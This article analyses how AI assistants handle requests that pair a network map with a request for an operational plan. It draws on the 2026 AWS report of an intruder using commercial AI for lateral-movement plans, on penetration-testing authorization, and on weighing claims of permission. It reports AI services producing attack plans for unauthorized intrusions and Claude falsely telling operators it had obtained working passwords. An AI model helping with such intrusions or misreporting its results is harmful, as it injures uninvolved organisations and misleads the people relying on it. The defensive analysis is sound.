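# How AI assistants should handle a full network map and a request for an operational plan

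## The request and the case that drew attention to it

People who run computer networks use AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude to read configuration files, trace faults and plan changes. Some users paste in a network map, or topology, which shows an organisation's machines, addresses, links and running services, and ask for an operational plan, which is an ordered list of actions to take on that network. The plan may be meant to repair the network, test its defences or attack it. An engineer, an incident responder (someone who investigates and contains a break-in), a hired security tester and an intruder can send nearly the same request, and the assistant must respond without knowing which of them sent it.

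An intruder sent such a request in early 2026, according to Amazon Web Services' *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), a report by Amazon's threat intelligence team. Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Cyber Threat Actor Uses GenAI to Compromise Fortinet Firewalls* (2026) dates the report to 20 February, two days after the last activity it covers.

Between 11 January and 18 February 2026 the intruder broke into more than 600 FortiGate devices in more than 55 countries. FortiGates are Fortinet firewalls that filter traffic between an organisation's internal network and the internet, and often let staff log in from outside. AWS judges that the intruder was a Russian-speaking individual or small group who wanted money and had no known link to a state. The intruder used at least two commercial AI services throughout, one for most of the planning and programming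 and another for help moving around inside a particular victim's network. In one instance the intruder submitted a victim's complete internal topology, including IP addresses, host names, running services and confirmed login details, and asked for a step-by-step plan to compromise further systems that the intruder's existing tools could not reach.

AWS learned of this from files the intruder had left on a publicly accessible server. Its report does not state what the assistant answered or what justification, if any, the intruder gave. The message may have included an authorization claim, a statement in the conversation that the user has permission, which the assistant cannot check by itself. It may have included some other story, or only the map and the question.

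The same files included AI-written attack plans with time estimates and expected success rates, so at least some requests for plans succeeded. CyberInsider (2026) summarises an independent researcher's account of what appears to be the same campaign, based on more than 1,400 files from an exposed server. According to that account, the intruder gave the results of mapping victims' networks to commercial models, including DeepSeek and Claude, and received step-by-step plans while the break-ins were under way, so the assistants probably did not refuse every request of this type. But neither account includes the reply to the request that AWS singles out. The case is therefore firm evidence that intruders send this request, but rather weak evidence of how assistants answer it. The lesson depends on the missing reply. If the assistant complied after reading a false story about a hired tester, it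 gave too much weight to a claim. If it complied when given only a map and a question, it needed even less persuasion. A refusal would count in favour of the safeguards.

### How much the help was worth

AWS rates the intruder's skill as low to medium. The intruder could run standard tools and automate routine jobs, but could not fix a failed attack or improvise another. The AI-written instructions were technically accurate, but the intruder struggled when a network differed from the plan. The intruder's notes record repeated failures against systems whose owners had installed security updates or closed off connections, and describe one victim's key systems as "well-protected". When faced with such defences, the intruder moved on to an easier target.

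The intruder took complete databases of account credentials from several of the easier targets. The intruder also went after backup servers, which AWS thinks may have been preparation for ransomware (software that locks an organisation's files until it pays).

On this evidence, AI mostly extended the attackers' reach. CRN's *AI Let ‘Unsophisticated’ Hacker Breach 600 Fortinet Firewalls, AWS Says* (2026) cites Amazon's chief security officer, Stephen Schmidt, on the scale of the operation and the resources and expertise it would previously have required. *AI Autopsy* (Williams, 2026) quotes Rishi Kaushal of the security company Entrust, who thinks the attackers became no smarter: "They just became faster and cheaper at the same time."

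The figure of 600 devices is a poor measure of that gain. Greig reports in *FBI, Secret Service add to warnings of FortiBleed credential stealing campaign* (2026) that by October 2026 another campaign had taken over more than 86,000 devices of the same make across 194 countries, with attackers relying on reused or leaked login details. The AWS intruder also got in through weak passwords and exploited no flaw in the firewalls. A large count may therefore reflect the owners' passwords more than the attacker's software. The AWS report's stronger claim is that an operation of this size would once have needed a larger and more skilled team. That is an expert judgement, since nobody ran the campaign without AI for comparison, but the details fit it. The number and variety of the intruder's custom programs would normally suggest a well-funded group of developers, yet the intruder could not get a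 failed attack working again.

The AWS findings may also understate how useful such help is now. This intruder was weakest at noticing that a step had failed and working out what to try instead. An agent, which is a model that can use tools and run commands as well as write text, can do much of that itself. Williams describes how the intruder had already configured a coding agent so that it could run attack tools on a victim's network without a person approving each command.

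Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published newer evidence in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), a report on misuse it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In most of the break-in campaigns it describes, AI carried out or coordinated the work directly, while people chose the targets and reviewed the theft of data. Anthropic judges the benefit to an attacker by speed, scale and depth, and its findings on depth differ from those of AWS. It reports that AI has made varied networks "trivial to understand and adjust to", and that the people in charge often do not understand a victim's network themselves and leave that part to the model. The intruder in the AWS case tried to hand over the same job of reading an unfamiliar network and deciding what to do next. Anthropic selected the most notable cases it had found, so they are no guide to ordinary misuse.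 They do suggest that the failures in the AWS report reflect the limits of one intruder and one way of working, which makes those failures a weak basis for assuming that a plan is harmless in unskilled hands.

### What a network map holds and who has one

A simple network map shows machines as boxes and the connections between them as lines. Each machine has an IP address, the number other machines use to reach it, and usually a host name, which often indicates what the machine does. The map may also list services, which are programs that accept connections, such as a database or a shared folder. Someone who combines these details can often tell where an organisation keeps its accounts and backups, and which machines can reach them.

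Network maps vary widely in detail. According to the University of Missouri System's *Network Diagram*, a diagram for an audit of payment card systems must show firewalls, routers, wireless networks, connections to outside companies, every link into and out of the network and the date of the last review. *Creating and maintaining a definitive view of your Operational Technology (OT) Architecture* describes a much fuller record. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wrote this guidance with agencies in six other countries, and CISA (2025), the US cybersecurity agency, announced it that September. The guidance recommends that organisations running operational technology, the computers that control industrial equipment, keep one continually updated account of their systems, with diagrams, inventories and configuration files. It also includes user credentials, encryption keys and the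 results of earlier security tests in the information they must protect.

NCSC calls this record a "high-value target", partly because facts of little use on their own can reveal a path of attack when combined, and a complete map shows them already combined. The guidance adds that industrial equipment stays in service for a long time, so leaked information about it stays useful too. Office networks change faster, so old maps of them lose their value sooner.

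The intruder's map came with working passwords. NCSC puts login details in a different group from diagrams, but in practice the two often appear together. According to AWS, a FortiGate configuration file can contain both the complete topology and recoverable passwords. An engineer who pastes such a file into a conversation to find a routing fault may hand over passwords without noticing, so their presence is a weak sign of bad intent. A note that somebody has tried the passwords and found that they work is a slightly stronger sign, though an incident responder or a hired tester could have good reason to write the same note.

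Many people have a legitimate reason to hold a network map. Network and security staff maintain it, contractors need it to install or run equipment, and incident responders need it too, though they may first see it on the day of the break-in. Auditors routinely ask for it. Under the payment card industry's security standard, as reproduced on the website WithPCI, assessors must examine the network diagram and interview staff about whether it is accurate. NCSC advises organisations to limit access to people who need the information for their work, and to bind outside parties by contract before sharing it. Even if an organisation follows this advice strictly, some people outside it will hold its map.

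In the AWS case, the intruder extracted full configurations from the victim's firewalls, which revealed the layout of the networks behind them. Having a map therefore does not show that the sender owns the network, even if the map is complete and accurate. But an assistant that treated every map of somebody else's network as stolen would turn away most consultants. Someone with every right to read a map may also have no right to act on it. Giving an auditor a diagram to check, for example, does not authorize the auditor to break into the machines it shows.

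### Ordinary reasons to ask for a plan

Most reasons for sending a network map with a request for a plan are routine. An organisation migrating to a new data centre or to rented cloud servers has to decide what to move first, which depends on which machines rely on which. Another common job is segmentation, which means dividing a network into zones so that a break-in in one does not spread to the rest. The engineer needs to know which connections the organisation can cut without stopping work, and the NCSC treats a record of what each machine must communicate with as essential for this. After an attack or a failure, staff need to work out the order in which to restore systems, often at short notice. They may also want a list of what to correct before an audit.

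Rules push organisations to keep maps and make plans of this sort. The *HIPAA Security Rule Notice of Proposed Rulemaking to Strengthen Cybersecurity*, a December 2024 proposal from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), would require health insurers, most health care providers and the companies that handle patient data for them to keep a network map and update it at least once a year. They would also have to segment their networks, write procedures for restoring certain systems within 72 hours and audit their compliance every year. The proposal is not yet law, and HHS has moved its target date for the final rule from May 2026 to July 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026).

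The same proposal would require a penetration test at least once a year. A penetration test is an attack on a system, made with the owner's permission, to find and report weaknesses. The permission normally sets out which systems the tester may touch and how. The penetration tester's request is the legitimate one most like the request in the AWS report. A tester who has reached one machine and wants to know whether an intruder could get from there to the accounts database is asking for a plan to compromise further systems, and may well attach a map and working passwords. The difference is that the tester has the owner's consent, which an assistant can't confirm from the text of the request.

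Security specialists call such knowledge and software dual-use, meaning useful for both defence and attack. In its advice to defenders, AWS notes that penetration testers use many of the same programs as the intruder every day, so finding them on a network does not prove a break-in, and investigators have to look at the circumstances. Answers about a network map can also be dual-use. An engineer segmenting a network and an intruder who wants to destroy the backups both need to know which machines can reach the backup server, and the same correct answer would help either of them. The overlap is only partial, however. A plan for closing unnecessary connections could show an intruder what is still open, but it is far from instructions for taking over the next machine.

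An assistant can make two kinds of error here. A false refusal is declining a legitimate request, which harms people like the hospital engineer with systems down and patients waiting, who must then do the work more slowly or turn to a less careful service. The other error is harmful compliance, or helping with an unauthorized attack, which harms an organisation that took no part in the conversation. When the assistant only writes text, somebody still has to carry out the plan, which the intruder in the AWS case often could not do. An agent with access to the network can carry it out itself, so its mistake may be a command that has already run on a stranger's machine. How often each error would occur under a given policy depends partly on who sends these requests. The case provides little evidence about that, since AWS describes one hostile request and gives no count of the legitimate ones.

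## How penetration testers establish permission

Penetration testers and their clients put permission in writing before a test starts, and two public guides describe what it should include. *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), written for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets out a procedure for US federal agencies. *Pre-engagement Interactions* is part of the Penetration Testing Execution Standard (PTES), a guide that experienced testers wrote for their own trade. Private companies don't have to follow either guide, so a genuine tester may lack some of the recommended documents.

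### Who can authorize a test

Scarfone and colleagues want at least two people to sign the rules of engagement, which are the agreed conditions of a test. These are the leader of the testing team and a senior manager at the client, such as its chief information or security officer. They also recommend that lawyers always help plan penetration tests, because the tests are so intrusive. PTES requires the client to sign a "Permission to Test" document before testing starts. The document states which systems and actions the permission covers, warns that testing can make systems unstable, and releases the tester from liability if systems crash.

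A manager can only give permission for systems that the organisation controls. PTES therefore advises testers to confirm that the client owns every target, including the mail server, the firewall and the hardware its website runs on, since many companies pay somebody else to run these. A tester who skips this step may break into a machine that belongs to another organisation, such as a hospital or a government agency.

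Scarfone and colleagues suggest looking up the client's addresses in public registration records, but this only works for addresses that are reachable from the internet. Machines inside an organisation usually have private addresses, which any organisation can reuse, so no public register shows who owns them. An AI assistant with web search could look up the public address of a firewall, but a map of the machines behind it might contain nothing it could look up except a few host names. Even a successful search would only identify the owner and wouldn't show that the user works for that owner.

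Testers need separate permission for systems that belong to third parties. Scarfone and colleagues write that if part of the client's network sits on another company's equipment, that company must usually consent in writing too. The same goes for machines that several organisations share, as is common with cloud hosting. Under PTES, testers should get the host's agreement and the name of a security contact there, in case the test turns up a weakness that affects other customers. Some hosts have their own forms or schedules for this. Testers also have to read the terms of the client's internet provider, which may block traffic that looks like an attack.

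Clients also have to decide whether to trust the tester. In Britain, the NCSC's CHECK scheme approves companies to test government systems and critical infrastructure. CREST, an international non-profit body, accredits testing companies and certifies individual testers. These schemes help clients choose a competent company, and an AI provider that checks its users could also draw on them. But accreditation does not give a tester permission to test any particular network, so an accredited tester who attacks the wrong company's servers is still an intruder.

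### Scope and rules of engagement

PTES separates the scope (what testers may test) from the rules of engagement (how they may test it). The NIST template puts both in one document. Either way, the scope should be specific. Scarfone and colleagues ask for a list of the addresses of systems that testers may test and a second list of systems that are off limits. For example, a client might exclude its payroll database because it can't risk an interruption.

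The rules then state which methods the tester may use, at what hours and from which machines. Some clients only allow testing outside business hours. The rules should also unambiguously list forbidden actions, such as creating or changing files. PTES advises testers to discuss any attempt to overload a system before making it, and to run it on an identical copy that nobody depends on. If the test includes tricking staff, the client should approve the cover stories in writing.

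Such detail matters for a request like the one in the AWS case, where the user wants to move from one machine to others. Permission to test the first machine does not automatically cover the second. A hired tester looking for a route to the accounts database also needs permission for the machines along the way, and the shortest route may run through one on the excluded list. If the user pastes in the scope, an assistant can check whether it covers the requested step, but it can't tell whether the client wrote the scope or the user made it up.

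Permission can also change or run out, so a document that was valid last month may not cover today's work. According to Scarfone and colleagues, a tester who wants to depart from the rules needs specific approval, normally in writing, from the person who signed them or whoever is in charge. Under PTES, both sides should sign a new statement of work before the tester does extra work, partly because people later disagree about who asked for what.

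### During and after the test

Before a test starts, the testers and the client exchange emergency contacts. PTES recommends listing everyone on the testing team and their manager, two technical contacts at the client, two at each target organisation that is not the client, and one senior manager. Each entry should give two ways of reaching the person at any hour and state whether that person may discuss the test.

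That last detail is important because many people at the client may not know about the test. In what Scarfone and colleagues describe as covert testing, senior management gives permission but does not tell the IT staff, so that the organisation can see how they respond. If someone rang the IT department to ask about a covert test, the staff would probably say in good faith that no test was under way. A useful check has to reach one of the few people who know, through a number that did not come from the tester alone.

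Testers keep a log as they work. Scarfone and colleagues say it should include at least the date and time, the tester's name, the machine the tester used, the target, the tool, the command and any comments. The log helps the client tell the tester's actions from a real attacker's, and it protects the tester if something breaks and the client looks for someone to blame.

The rules should also state when to stop. A tester may have to stop after reaching an agreed level of access, or when the next step would cause damage. If the test harms the network, or the tester finds signs of a real intruder, Scarfone and colleagues recommend stopping work on the affected systems until the client has dealt with the problem and approved a restart. Somebody has to notice when one of these conditions is met, so an agent that runs the commands needs to know the conditions and have a way to reach a person who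 can decide whether to continue.

#### Client data

Scarfone and colleagues want testers to encrypt a client's network details, restrict who can see them and destroy them when the client requires it, because an intruder could also use them. Some clients bar outside testers from accessing the data after they deliver the final report. PTES adds that testers should often avoid viewing sensitive records. They can prove they reached a patient database by recording its structure and access settings, without opening the records.

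Neither guide discusses how these duties apply when a tester uses an AI assistant. A tester who pastes a client's network map into a commercial assistant sends it to another company. The non-disclosure agreements that Scarfone and colleagues describe forbid testers to reveal restricted information to anyone the client has not approved, which could include the assistant's provider. A careful tester would ask the client first, or replace the real names and addresses with invented ones. A tester who is following the rules may therefore send an anonymized map, though one who is careless about data may leave the real names in. An intruder could also remove the names, and would have reason to if they identified the victim.

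#### The final report

A penetration test ends in a report that lists the weaknesses and recommends fixes. Scarfone and colleagues also ask for the underlying causes, such as a habit of installing security updates late, because fixing one machine does little if the same habit leaves others exposed. Testers report the most serious findings immediately. The client may later pay for a second test to check the repairs. An attack plan is only a step towards the report, and testers usually also need help with the repairs and the writing.

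### The law on authorization

The main federal law against computer break-ins in the United States is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. The act makes it a crime to obtain information from a computer by intentionally accessing it without authorization or by exceeding the access one has. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed their access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, but not when they view information they are allowed to see for an improper purpose. On that reading, a tester who knowingly goes from a permitted system into an excluded one could face the same charge as an intruder.

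Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to access a computer's programs or data while knowing that the access is unauthorized. Consent counts only if it comes from someone entitled to control that access. If a manager signs off on testing a server that belongs to another company, the access is still unauthorized, although a tester who honestly relies on the signature may not commit the offence because they don't know this.

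Neither Act has a general exception for people who mean well. Security researchers have long complained about this, since many of them look for flaws in products and websites that nobody hired them to test. In May 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors to decline charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. The policy covers researchers who access a computer solely to test for, investigate or correct a flaw, do so in a way designed to avoid harm, and use the results primarily to improve security or safety. It does not cover people who look for flaws in order to extort a system's owner. State prosecutors are not bound by the policy, and a company can still sue under the Act.

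In December 2025 Britain's security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was considering a similar protection, a statutory defence for researchers who find and report flaws, provided they keep to certain safeguards.

These protections matter to an assistant because a user may honestly claim to be doing security research without having anyone's permission. Many tasks, such as studying a program on the researcher's own computer, don't require permission. The request in the AWS case is harder to count as such research, because moving through a stranger's internal network with working passwords is difficult to describe as testing designed to avoid harm, whatever the person's motives. Whether an assistant should help with a plan of that kind depends on the owner's consent.

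### The Iowa courthouse arrests

In 2019 an Iowa sheriff arrested two penetration testers, Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn, who had a contract and a letter of authorization. They worked for Coalfire, a Colorado security company that Iowa's state court administration had hired to test its buildings and networks. Soon after midnight on 11 September the two men entered the Dallas County Courthouse, set off an alarm and waited for the police.

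According to KrebsOnSecurity's *Iowa Prosecutors Drop Charges Against Men Hired to Test Their Security* (2020), the men showed the deputies a letter that described the job and listed state employees who could confirm it, with their mobile numbers. The deputies called some of those employees and seemed satisfied. In *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* (2026), the men write that six deputies and officers checked their identities and authorization and told them they were free to go.

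Then the sheriff, Chad Leonard, arrived. According to Reason's *Brickbat* (2026), Leonard insisted that he controlled the courthouse and nobody else could authorize such a test. He also believed the men had broken their contract, which barred them from forcing doors open or tampering with alarms. They had used a tool to slip the lock, and he thought they had tried to turn off the alarm, which Coalfire denied. Not all the telephone checks had confirmed the men's permission. One person named in the letter had not answered, and another had said he did not believe the men had permission for physical break-ins.

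The documents conflicted. Slashdot's *County Pays $600,000 To Pentesters It Arrested For Assessing Courthouse Security* quotes an Ars Technica report which found that the rules of engagement explicitly allowed lockpicking, as long as it caused no significant damage. A tester could consider slipping a lock permitted, while a sheriff could consider it forcing a door.

The client was also unclear about what it had authorized. The Associated Press (2019) reported that a law firm the state courts hired to investigate found the contract ambiguous about testing after business hours. The firm blamed poor supervision and found no sign of deception by either side. It also concluded that the state courts appeared to control security in the courtrooms, jury rooms and judges' chambers, but that their authority over the rest of the building was uncertain. Court administrators had earlier said they hired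 Coalfire to test electronic access to records and not "forced entry into a building", but the Associated Press noted that the contract seemed to plan for attempts to break in.

The two men spent nearly 24 hours in jail before being released on $100,000 bail. Prosecutors charged them with burglary and possessing burglary tools, later reduced the charges to trespass, and finally dropped the case on 30 January 2020. The Justice Department's later policy on computer research would not have protected them, because the charges were under state law for entering a building.

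The men sued the county and the sheriff for wrongful arrest and defamation. The parties settled on 21 January 2026, with the defendants agreeing to pay $600,000 and the men agreeing to drop their claims (Diaz, 2026, *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard*). De Mercurio and Wynn regard the settlement as confirmation that their work was authorized. It supports their complaint about the arrest, but it does not decide who had the power to permit a test of that building.

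Coalfire's chief executive, Tom McAndrew, told KrebsOnSecurity that the company had not known that the state owned some things in the courthouse and the county owned others. He said Coalfire would typically have treated a chief security officer's request to test certain IP addresses as enough permission. McAndrew also complained that the industry had no standard for the legal side of such work. His complaint is only partly fair, because the 2008 NIST guide already called for testers to get written consent from other owners and, for physical tests, to carry a signed form to show the police. Coalfire had the form but not the county's agreement.

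The chief justice of Iowa responded by banning physical break-ins and after-hours entry by testers. He ordered a lawyer to review every testing contract and told court administrators to consult local officials. The new rules would probably have prevented the arrests, though De Mercurio and Wynn argue that Iowa's restrictions since then have left dangerous weaknesses unexamined.

A computer network can have the same problem when a parent company, a subsidiary and a hosting firm each control part of it. The deputies could read the letter, talk to the two men and make phone calls, and they still got conflicting answers. An assistant that reads the same letter in a conversation has much less information. Even if it could confirm the letter was real, it would not know whether the person who signed it had the right to do so.

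### What testers know before they start

How much a tester knows at the start depends on which attacker the client wants to imitate. Scarfone and colleagues recommend giving a tester who is imitating an outsider little more than the addresses to target, so the tester has to find out the rest. To imitate a dishonest employee, or an intruder who is already inside, the client lets the tester start within the network and tells them what such a person would know. Depending on the goals, that can be as much as a network administrator knows, which would normally include a map.

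Testers often call a test with full prior knowledge a white-box test, and one with almost none a black-box test. PTES advises that a full or partial white-box test may give the client better value, unless a regulation requires a black-box test. The main reason is that clients pay for a fixed number of days, so a tester who spends half of them mapping the network has fewer left for finding weaknesses. Real attackers don't have this time limit. A client that wants both kinds of test usually runs the black-box test first, because testers who do both can't forget the map once they have seen it.

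A complete network map is not suspicious in itself, because a tester who started with nothing may have built a detailed one by the end of the first week. Passwords are slightly more informative. Scarfone and colleagues recommend that when testers need administrator access, the client create a separate account for each of them and disable it afterwards. One account in the tester's name fits that arrangement better than a list of other people's passwords. But testers also routinely check whether passwords are easy to crack, so a genuine tester may have such a list. The rules of engagement determine whether that tester may use the passwords, and on which machines.

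### What an assistant can check

The table compares what a user can show an assistant in conversation with what somebody would have to confirm by other means.

| Element of permission | What the assistant can read | What needs checking elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Authority to permit the test | A manager's name and title, or a pasted letter | Whether that person signed it and controls the systems |
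| Tester's identity | A claimed employer or accreditation | Whether the employer and the accrediting body confirm it, and whether the user is that person |
| Scope | Permitted and excluded systems, and whether the requested step fits them | Whether the client agreed to this list and it is still current |
| Rules of engagement | Dates, methods and forbidden actions | Whether both sides signed these rules or have since changed them |
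| Third-party systems | Signs in the map of a cloud host or another company | The host's terms, or the other owner's written consent |
| Emergency contacts | Names and telephone numbers | Whether an independently found number reaches someone who knows about the test |
| Activity log | Extracts that the user pastes in | The full log, and whether it matches the client's own records |
| Stopping conditions | The stated limits, and any mention of a crash or another intruder | The state of the network, and whether the client has approved a restart |
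| Client data | Whether the message contains passwords or personal records | Whether the client lets the tester share them with an AI provider |
| Final report | A draft, or questions about repairs | Whether the client is expecting the report and receives it |

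## What a claim of permission or good intent is worth as evidence

An intruder can type "I have permission to test this network" as easily as a hired tester who does have permission. The claim still carries some information if one kind of user makes it more often than the other, and the larger that difference is, the more the claim should count.

Models tend to acknowledge that they cannot verify a user's claims. In *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (2026), a user claimed to be the developer of several assistants. ChatGPT, Claude, Qwen and Mistral all answered that they could not verify this from the conversation, and explained that a claim in ordinary language is not authenticated evidence. But most of what people tell an assistant is unverified, and most of that is probably true, so an assistant that ignored every unverified statement would be nearly useless.

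### Bayes' rule with invented numbers

Bayes' rule is a formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. It is simplest in odds. If 1 user in 100 is malicious, the odds of malice are 1 to 99. The rule is then:

odds after the evidence = odds before it × (share of malicious users who produce the evidence ÷ share of honest users who produce it)

Statisticians call the fraction in brackets the likelihood ratio. A ratio above 1 raises the chance of malice, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves it unchanged.

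The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that 1 request in 100 comes from a malicious user, and that 60% of honest users and 90% of malicious ones claim permission. Malicious users are then 1.5 times as likely to make the claim, so it changes the odds of malice from 1:99 to 1.5:99 and raises the probability from 1% to about 1.5%. Now suppose that 0.5% of honest users and 20% of malicious ones ask for help concealing their actions. Malicious users are 40 times as likely to ask for this, so the request changes the original odds to 40:99, a probability of about 29%.

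| What the user does (invented figures) | Honest users | Malicious users | Likelihood ratio | Chance of malice afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims permission | 60% | 90% | 1.5 | 1.5% |
| Makes no such claim | 40% | 10% | 0.25 | 0.25% |
| Asks to conceal actions | 0.5% | 20% | 40 | 29% |
| Does not ask to conceal actions | 99.5% | 80% | 0.8 | 0.8% |

In this example the claim counts slightly against the user, because intruders have more reason to make it. If only 30% of malicious users claimed permission, it would count slightly in the user's favour, lowering the chance of malice to 0.5%. Either way, the claim changes the estimate very little, because both groups make it often.

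Even when a user asks for concealment, an honest explanation is more likely than not. In the example's 20,000 requests, 40 malicious users and 99 honest ones would ask for concealment. Most of the malicious users never ask to hide anything (last row of the table), so a request without that warning sign is only a little safer than average.

The starting figure matters as much as the ratio. If only 1 user in 1,000 were malicious, the chance that someone making the same concealment request was malicious would be about 4%. If 1 in 10 were, it would be about 82%. Nobody has published the true share of malicious users for requests like the one in the AWS case, and it must vary with the task. People who want a network map tidied up are surely more often honest than people who attach working passwords and ask how to take over the next machine.

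A test set can hide this problem. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) point out that misuse is rare in the world but common in any benchmark built to study it. They therefore measure how much misuse a monitor catches while wrongly flagging fewer than 10% of harmless conversations, rather than use a standard accuracy score that changes with the share of harmful examples. But 10% is a high limit for a monitor used on real traffic. If 1 user in 100 were malicious, a monitor that caught all of them and wrongly flagged 10% of the rest would flag about ten honest users for each malicious one.

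### Several signals at once

An assistant usually sees more than one signal, and if the signals are independent within each group of users, their ratios multiply. Someone who both claims permission and asks for concealment would then have a combined ratio of 60 and about a 38% chance of being malicious. But signals often aren't independent. A job title, an employer's name and a letter of permission may all be parts of one story, true or false, and multiplying their ratios would count that story three times.

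Researchers in neighbouring fields use the same rule to judge people over time. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026) models a scammer who estimates whether the person replying is a real victim or is wasting the scammer's time, and who revises that estimate after every message. *A Bayesian Correlated Equilibrium for Early Insider-Threat Detection* (2026) similarly uses a running estimate of the loyalty of each user inside an organisation. An employer who monitors its own systems can see what people do there, but an assistant that only writes text mostly sees what they choose to tell it.

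That choice seriously weakens any fixed list of warning signs. If intruders learned that asking to delete logs led to a refusal, most would stop asking. In the example, if the share of malicious users who ask fell from 20% to 1%, the ratio would fall from 40 to 2, and the chance that a user who asks is malicious would be about 2%. A signal stays reliable longer if intruders have to give it to get useful help. For example, someone who needs a way past a particular firewall can't easily avoid mentioning it, even if they don't say why they need to get past it.

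### The half of the figures that exists

The closest thing to real data is Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), which covers 832 accounts that the company banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It matches each account's activity to ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. Of these accounts, 84.4% were used to seek help with evading defences. Only 54 (6.5%) were used to seek help with lateral movement, moving from one machine to others inside a network, as the intruder in the AWS case wanted to do.

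Using 84.4% in the formula as the malicious users' share would be a mistake. The study has no matching figure for honest users, and the ratio depends on that figure. It would be about 84 if 1% of honest users asked for the same kinds of help, and about 2 if 40% of honest security testers did. The ATT&CK category is also much wider than hiding traces. It includes disguising a program so that security software misses it, which hired testers also do when a client wants to know whether that software works. The 832 accounts are ones that Anthropic caught and could describe in detail, and intruders who asked for evasion may have been easier to notice.

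Guru and colleagues gave every account a risk score out of 100. Lateral movement was the best single marker of a high score, and the accounts that sought it averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. All of these accounts were malicious, so the difference suggests that an intruder who asks for lateral movement is more dangerous than most. It is only weak evidence that a person who asks for it is an intruder, because penetration testers need it too.

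Technical sophistication was a poor guide to risk, with a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the risk score, where 1 would be a perfect match. According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a shorter account of the study, the least skilled users used about 16 different techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. An assistant therefore has little reason to be less careful with someone who writes like a beginner.

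A designer has to estimate the missing half of the ratio. One factor in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) is how often legitimate users would be expected to make a request, which is a rough version of that half.

### What each signal is worth

An intent signal is anything in a request that changes how likely it is that the user means harm. These signals rarely include an open statement of purpose. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* quotes Jacob Klein, who leads threat intelligence at Anthropic, as saying of biology cases that people do not announce a plan to build a weapon the way a comic book character would. Intruders have the same reason to keep quiet. The weights suggested here for each signal are judgements, since nobody has measured how much each one changes the likelihood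 that the user means harm.

#### Job titles and professional language

A job title is weak evidence because it is very easy to fake. So are the phrases "our network", "pentest" and "authorized", which *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) counts as signs of authorization when it sorts messages. A missing title also means little, because an engineer dealing with a fault may see no reason to introduce themselves.

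Even a true account of someone's professional background is also weak evidence of permission or good intent. In its September 2026 misuse report, Anthropic describes an attacker who claimed to have collected legitimate bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting security flaws. The payments, of $2,000 and $5,000, supposedly came from two companies the attacker had also broken into and extorted. In another group, one operator had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for offensive work at a second. Either could have truthfully described a professional background to an assistant, and perhaps supplied documents to support it.

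Even good information about an account holder is useful only if the account holder is making the request. Some of the attackers in that report used stolen API keys, the secret codes that identify a paying customer's software, so their requests seemed to the provider to come from the keys' rightful owners.

#### A pasted scope document

A scope document is harder to make up than a job title because its details have to fit together, but an AI model can write a convincing one in a minute. Intruders may also have such files already. Anthropic found one intruder who kept a scope file for each target and used it to direct AI agents. A document's format is therefore almost no evidence that the network's owner consented.

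The scope document's contents are more useful, because they commit the user to limits that an assistant can compare with later requests. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) proposes that systems report separately whether an action follows the stated rules, as a pass or fail, and how well it fits the user's intent, as an explicitly uncertain score. The paper is about agents that misread what their users want, and it argues that calling intent "verified" is misleading because there is nothing definite to verify it against. The argument also applies to users who may be lying, since an assistant can only estimate whether their scope document is honest.

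#### The map and the passwords

Engineers, testers and intruders all have network maps, so having one is very weak evidence about whether a user has permission. The map's form may be slightly better evidence. A diagram with an owner and a review date suggests a maintained record, while raw scan results suggest that somebody has been exploring the network. But incident responders and testers also explore networks, and an intruder may have stolen the maintained diagram.

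Describing passwords as "confirmed" is a little more informative, because administrators usually don't need to say that their own passwords work, though testers and responders may. An intruder can avoid this signal by leaving out the word. The word may also be wrong. In a campaign that Anthropic disrupted in 2025, Claude sometimes told its operators that it had obtained passwords that didn't work.

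#### Systems the user cannot reach

People who run a network can normally get access by asking a colleague or changing a setting. A user who has a map and passwords but can't reach the backup server is therefore more likely than most to be an outsider. The user can't easily hide this sign, because getting help requires describing the obstacle. But it doesn't distinguish an intruder from a hired tester, whose job may be to find out whether that server is reachable. Insiders can also lose access, since engineers sometimes lock themselves out during failed updates and attackers lock out the staff responding to them.

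The kind of help a user wants may distinguish an honest user from an intruder better than the obstacle they describe. An engineer who has lost access to a server can usually use the hosting company's recovery process or connect to the machine directly in the server room. If a user turns down every option that involves the server's owner, there are far fewer honest explanations for the request.

#### Requests to hide traces

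This is the strongest signal on the list, but it has honest explanations. Logs fill disks, and some contain personal data that the organisation must delete. Testers remove their own tools and accounts when they finish, and in a covert test they also try not to alert the client's staff.

Those reasons explain why a tester would stay quiet and clean up, but hardly ever why one would destroy the client's record of what happened, since testers are supposed to document their work. An assistant should therefore give far more weight to a request to erase the victim's logs than to a question about which activities set off an alarm.

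#### Contradictions between messages

A user who writes "our firewall" in one message and "their firewall" in the next may still be honest. Consultants say "our" about their clients' networks, colleagues share accounts, and people writing in a second language pick the wrong word. A contradiction about the purpose of the work or who owns the system is more serious than a slip about a date.

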